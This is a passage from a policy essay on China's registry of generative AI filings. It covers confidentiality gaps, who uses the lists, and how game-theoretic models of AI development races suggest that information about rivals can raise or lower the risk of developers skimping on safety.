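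The protection still has gaps. The article sets no rules for how officials store the documents or when they must delete them. It forbids only unlawful sharing, so other state bodies could presumably get the material wherever another law allows it. A company that suspected a leak would also struggle to prove it, since a rival could have thought of the same data sources independently.

A foreign company has a further reason to worry because the Chinese state owns some of its competitors, including China Mobile, which has dozens of AI entries. Officials may therefore have a motive to pass secrets to these competitors that they wouldn't have if the competitors were private, though this doesn't show that they do so. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers share their most sensitive details with outside reviewers under non-disclosure agreements. A company filing in China has to rely instead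 on a legal duty of confidentiality that the state both writes and enforces.

### Who has used the lists

Analysts and investors account for most documented uses of the information. Trivium China turned the lists into a spreadsheet, which Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* recommended. By its count, the tools came from about 2,353 companies, and the spreadsheet listed each tool's name, function, province and approval date. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, discussed the search for the next DeepSeek on the Sinica Podcast. Stockbrokers have used the algorithm registry to spot new products, and investors' lawyers check whether an AI company has filed.

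Chinese app stores use the filings to decide which apps to carry. Huawei offers its own AI and also runs a store that checks the filings of other companies' AI apps, so it may learn before most of the market that a small developer has a product ready.

Chinese regulators also use the filings to find and deal with illegal practices, according to Pi and colleagues, and other authorities rely on them when awarding subsidies or licensing phones.

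It is much harder to find a competitor that publicly changed a price or launch date because of an entry, or a foreign government that based a decision on one. Companies rarely explain such choices and governments often keep their analysis secret, so some of these uses may have no public record.

### A race between speed and safety

In theory, even accurate information about a rival can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

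Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it will accept almost any risk to win.

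The maximum capability, μ, determines how tempting it is to skip precautions. Skipping all of them adds one point to a team's score. That is enough for even the weakest team to overtake the strongest if capabilities range from 0 to 0.1, but usually not if they range from 0 to 10.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. Under no information, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under public information, every team knows everyone's. In each condition, the teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

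### A race with two teams

If two teams have maximum enmity (e = 1), capabilities between 0 and 2, and no information, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.

With private information, each team chooses a safety level of x ÷ (e + 1), which here is half its capability. Strong teams will probably win even if they are careful, so they take fewer risks than weak teams.

With public information, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead over the other team, divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies these rules to three races, and the last row gives the average over all possible races.

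| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk of disaster, private information | Risk of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 55% | 20% |
| Average | | 33% | 42% |

The risk in the closest race more than triples when the teams learn each other's capability. If the leader, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0. A rival with a capability of 1.3 can beat that score by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The rival will do this because an almost 30 per cent chance of success is better for it than the zero it gets if the leader succeeds. The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay in front. It can stop at 0.2, because the rival would then have to drop all its precautions just to match the leader's score.

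The other two races become safer with public information because the weaker team can see that it has little hope of winning. Public information is still worse on average, because close races are common. With public information, the winner's safety level falls below 0.5 when the two capabilities are less than 0.5 apart, which happens in about 44 per cent of races. With private information, it falls below 0.5 only when both teams have a capability below 1, which happens in 25 per cent of races.

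The result can reverse when the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. If e and μ are both 0.5, the average risk is 78 per cent with private information, 67 per cent with public information and 50 per cent with no information. In this model, the teams are always safest when they know nothing, but whether knowing only their own capability is safer than knowing everyone's depends on the circumstances.

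### Adding luck to the race

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, even if its lead is tiny. In real research a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let chance affect the outcome of a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with this probability:

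exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably the better score wins. The race is a coin toss when m is 0, and the better score almost always wins when m is very large, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

A state gains more by cutting corners when decisiveness (m) is higher. Suppose two states have equal scores and one reduces its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent if m is 1, to about 65 per cent if m is 6, and to more than 99 per cent if m is 50. In each case, the chance of disaster if it wins rises by 10 percentage points. Few states would accept that risk to improve their chance of winning by 2.5 points, but many would accept it for 49 points.

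Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, which assumes fairly high enmity, public information becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness reaches m = 6. Below that point, knowing more about the rival makes the race safer on average, because states that are far apart compete less and states that are close gain little from taking risks. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

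Four historical cases illustrate the theory. In one, the United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. It then gave its own delayed programme a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. In another, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and didn't set off a race with its rivals. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they can't test the theory because they were chosen to illustrate it.

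Models also differ on how a large gap affects risk. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, as described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which covers similar races, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. So an outsider can't infer from even an accurate estimate of a rival's lead whether publishing it would be safe.

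### What an entry adds to what rivals know

These results all concern knowledge of capability, and appearing on the CAC's lists is very weak evidence of capability. A company that reads the lists is still close to the private-information case, in which it knows its own capability but has to guess its rivals'. Open weights and published test results bring the industry much closer to public information than the filings do.

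The lists show who is taking part, and the number of teams also affects risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the worked example, raising the number of teams from two to five increases the risk from 33 to 67 per cent under private information, and from 42 to 67 per cent under public information. A company that discovered three serious new rivals through the lists might therefore take more risks.

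But few of the companies on the lists are competing to build the first transformative AI. A developer that adapts Qwen to answer tax questions, for example, is not. An analyst who wanted to count the serious teams would have to identify them by other means, and would then have little need for the lists.

Disclosure can also make companies more careful. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers may improve their safety practices when competitors publicly show better ones, because they want to be seen as the best in their class. The CAC's lists can't have this effect, since they don't distinguish a company that barely passed the safety tests from one with an almost perfect score.

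### Launch dates in China

A better argument that the filings affect competition at home is that they show when a rival may be about to launch, regardless of how capable its AI is. For example, a Chinese phone maker might plan to release a new assistant in March, after two more months of testing. If it then reads that Apple has permission to launch, it might skip the tests and release the assistant in January for fear of losing customers over the Spring Festival, even though it knows nothing about the quality of Apple's AI. Every phone maker on the July notice could have reasoned this way on the same day.

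The phone maker would have been reacting to a weak signal, though. Apple's entry appeared five months before its planned release, so a rival that rushed out a product in August would have given up months of testing needlessly. Many other entries appear after the launch, too late for a rival to release a product first.

A developer in a hurry can't skip the content tests required for the filing, but it can skip tests for dangerous capabilities, which the state doesn't require. A race to launch may therefore reduce the effort spent on the most serious dangers while leaving content controls intact.

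The race to launch phone assistants is also less decisive than the one in the theory. A company that launches a month late loses some sales but can still compete the following year. Better information about rivals should usually reduce risk in such a market, by the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Developers that expect AI to speed up their own research may see the race for the best model as more decisive, because a small lead could grow.

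### Thousands of entries seen from abroad

Foreign governments could mistake the number of entries for a measure of China's strength in AI. Gradient Flow wrote that the registry gave "unprecedented visibility into China's AI ecosystem". An official who doesn't know what the entries are might conclude that China has thousands of strong AI developers and that American companies must not slow down for safety.

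Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them by 1959. The United States rapidly built up its own force. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to the American belief that the country was behind, while the Soviet Union was making unproven claims about its missiles.

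The comparison has limits, because AI is much easier to inspect than a missile force was in the 1950s. A government can try most Chinese chatbots, download many of the models behind them and measure how they perform. It can also read the entries, which include thousands of small companies with one product each, and shopping assistants alongside general-purpose models. An official who does this is more likely to lower an exaggerated estimate of China's strength than to raise it.
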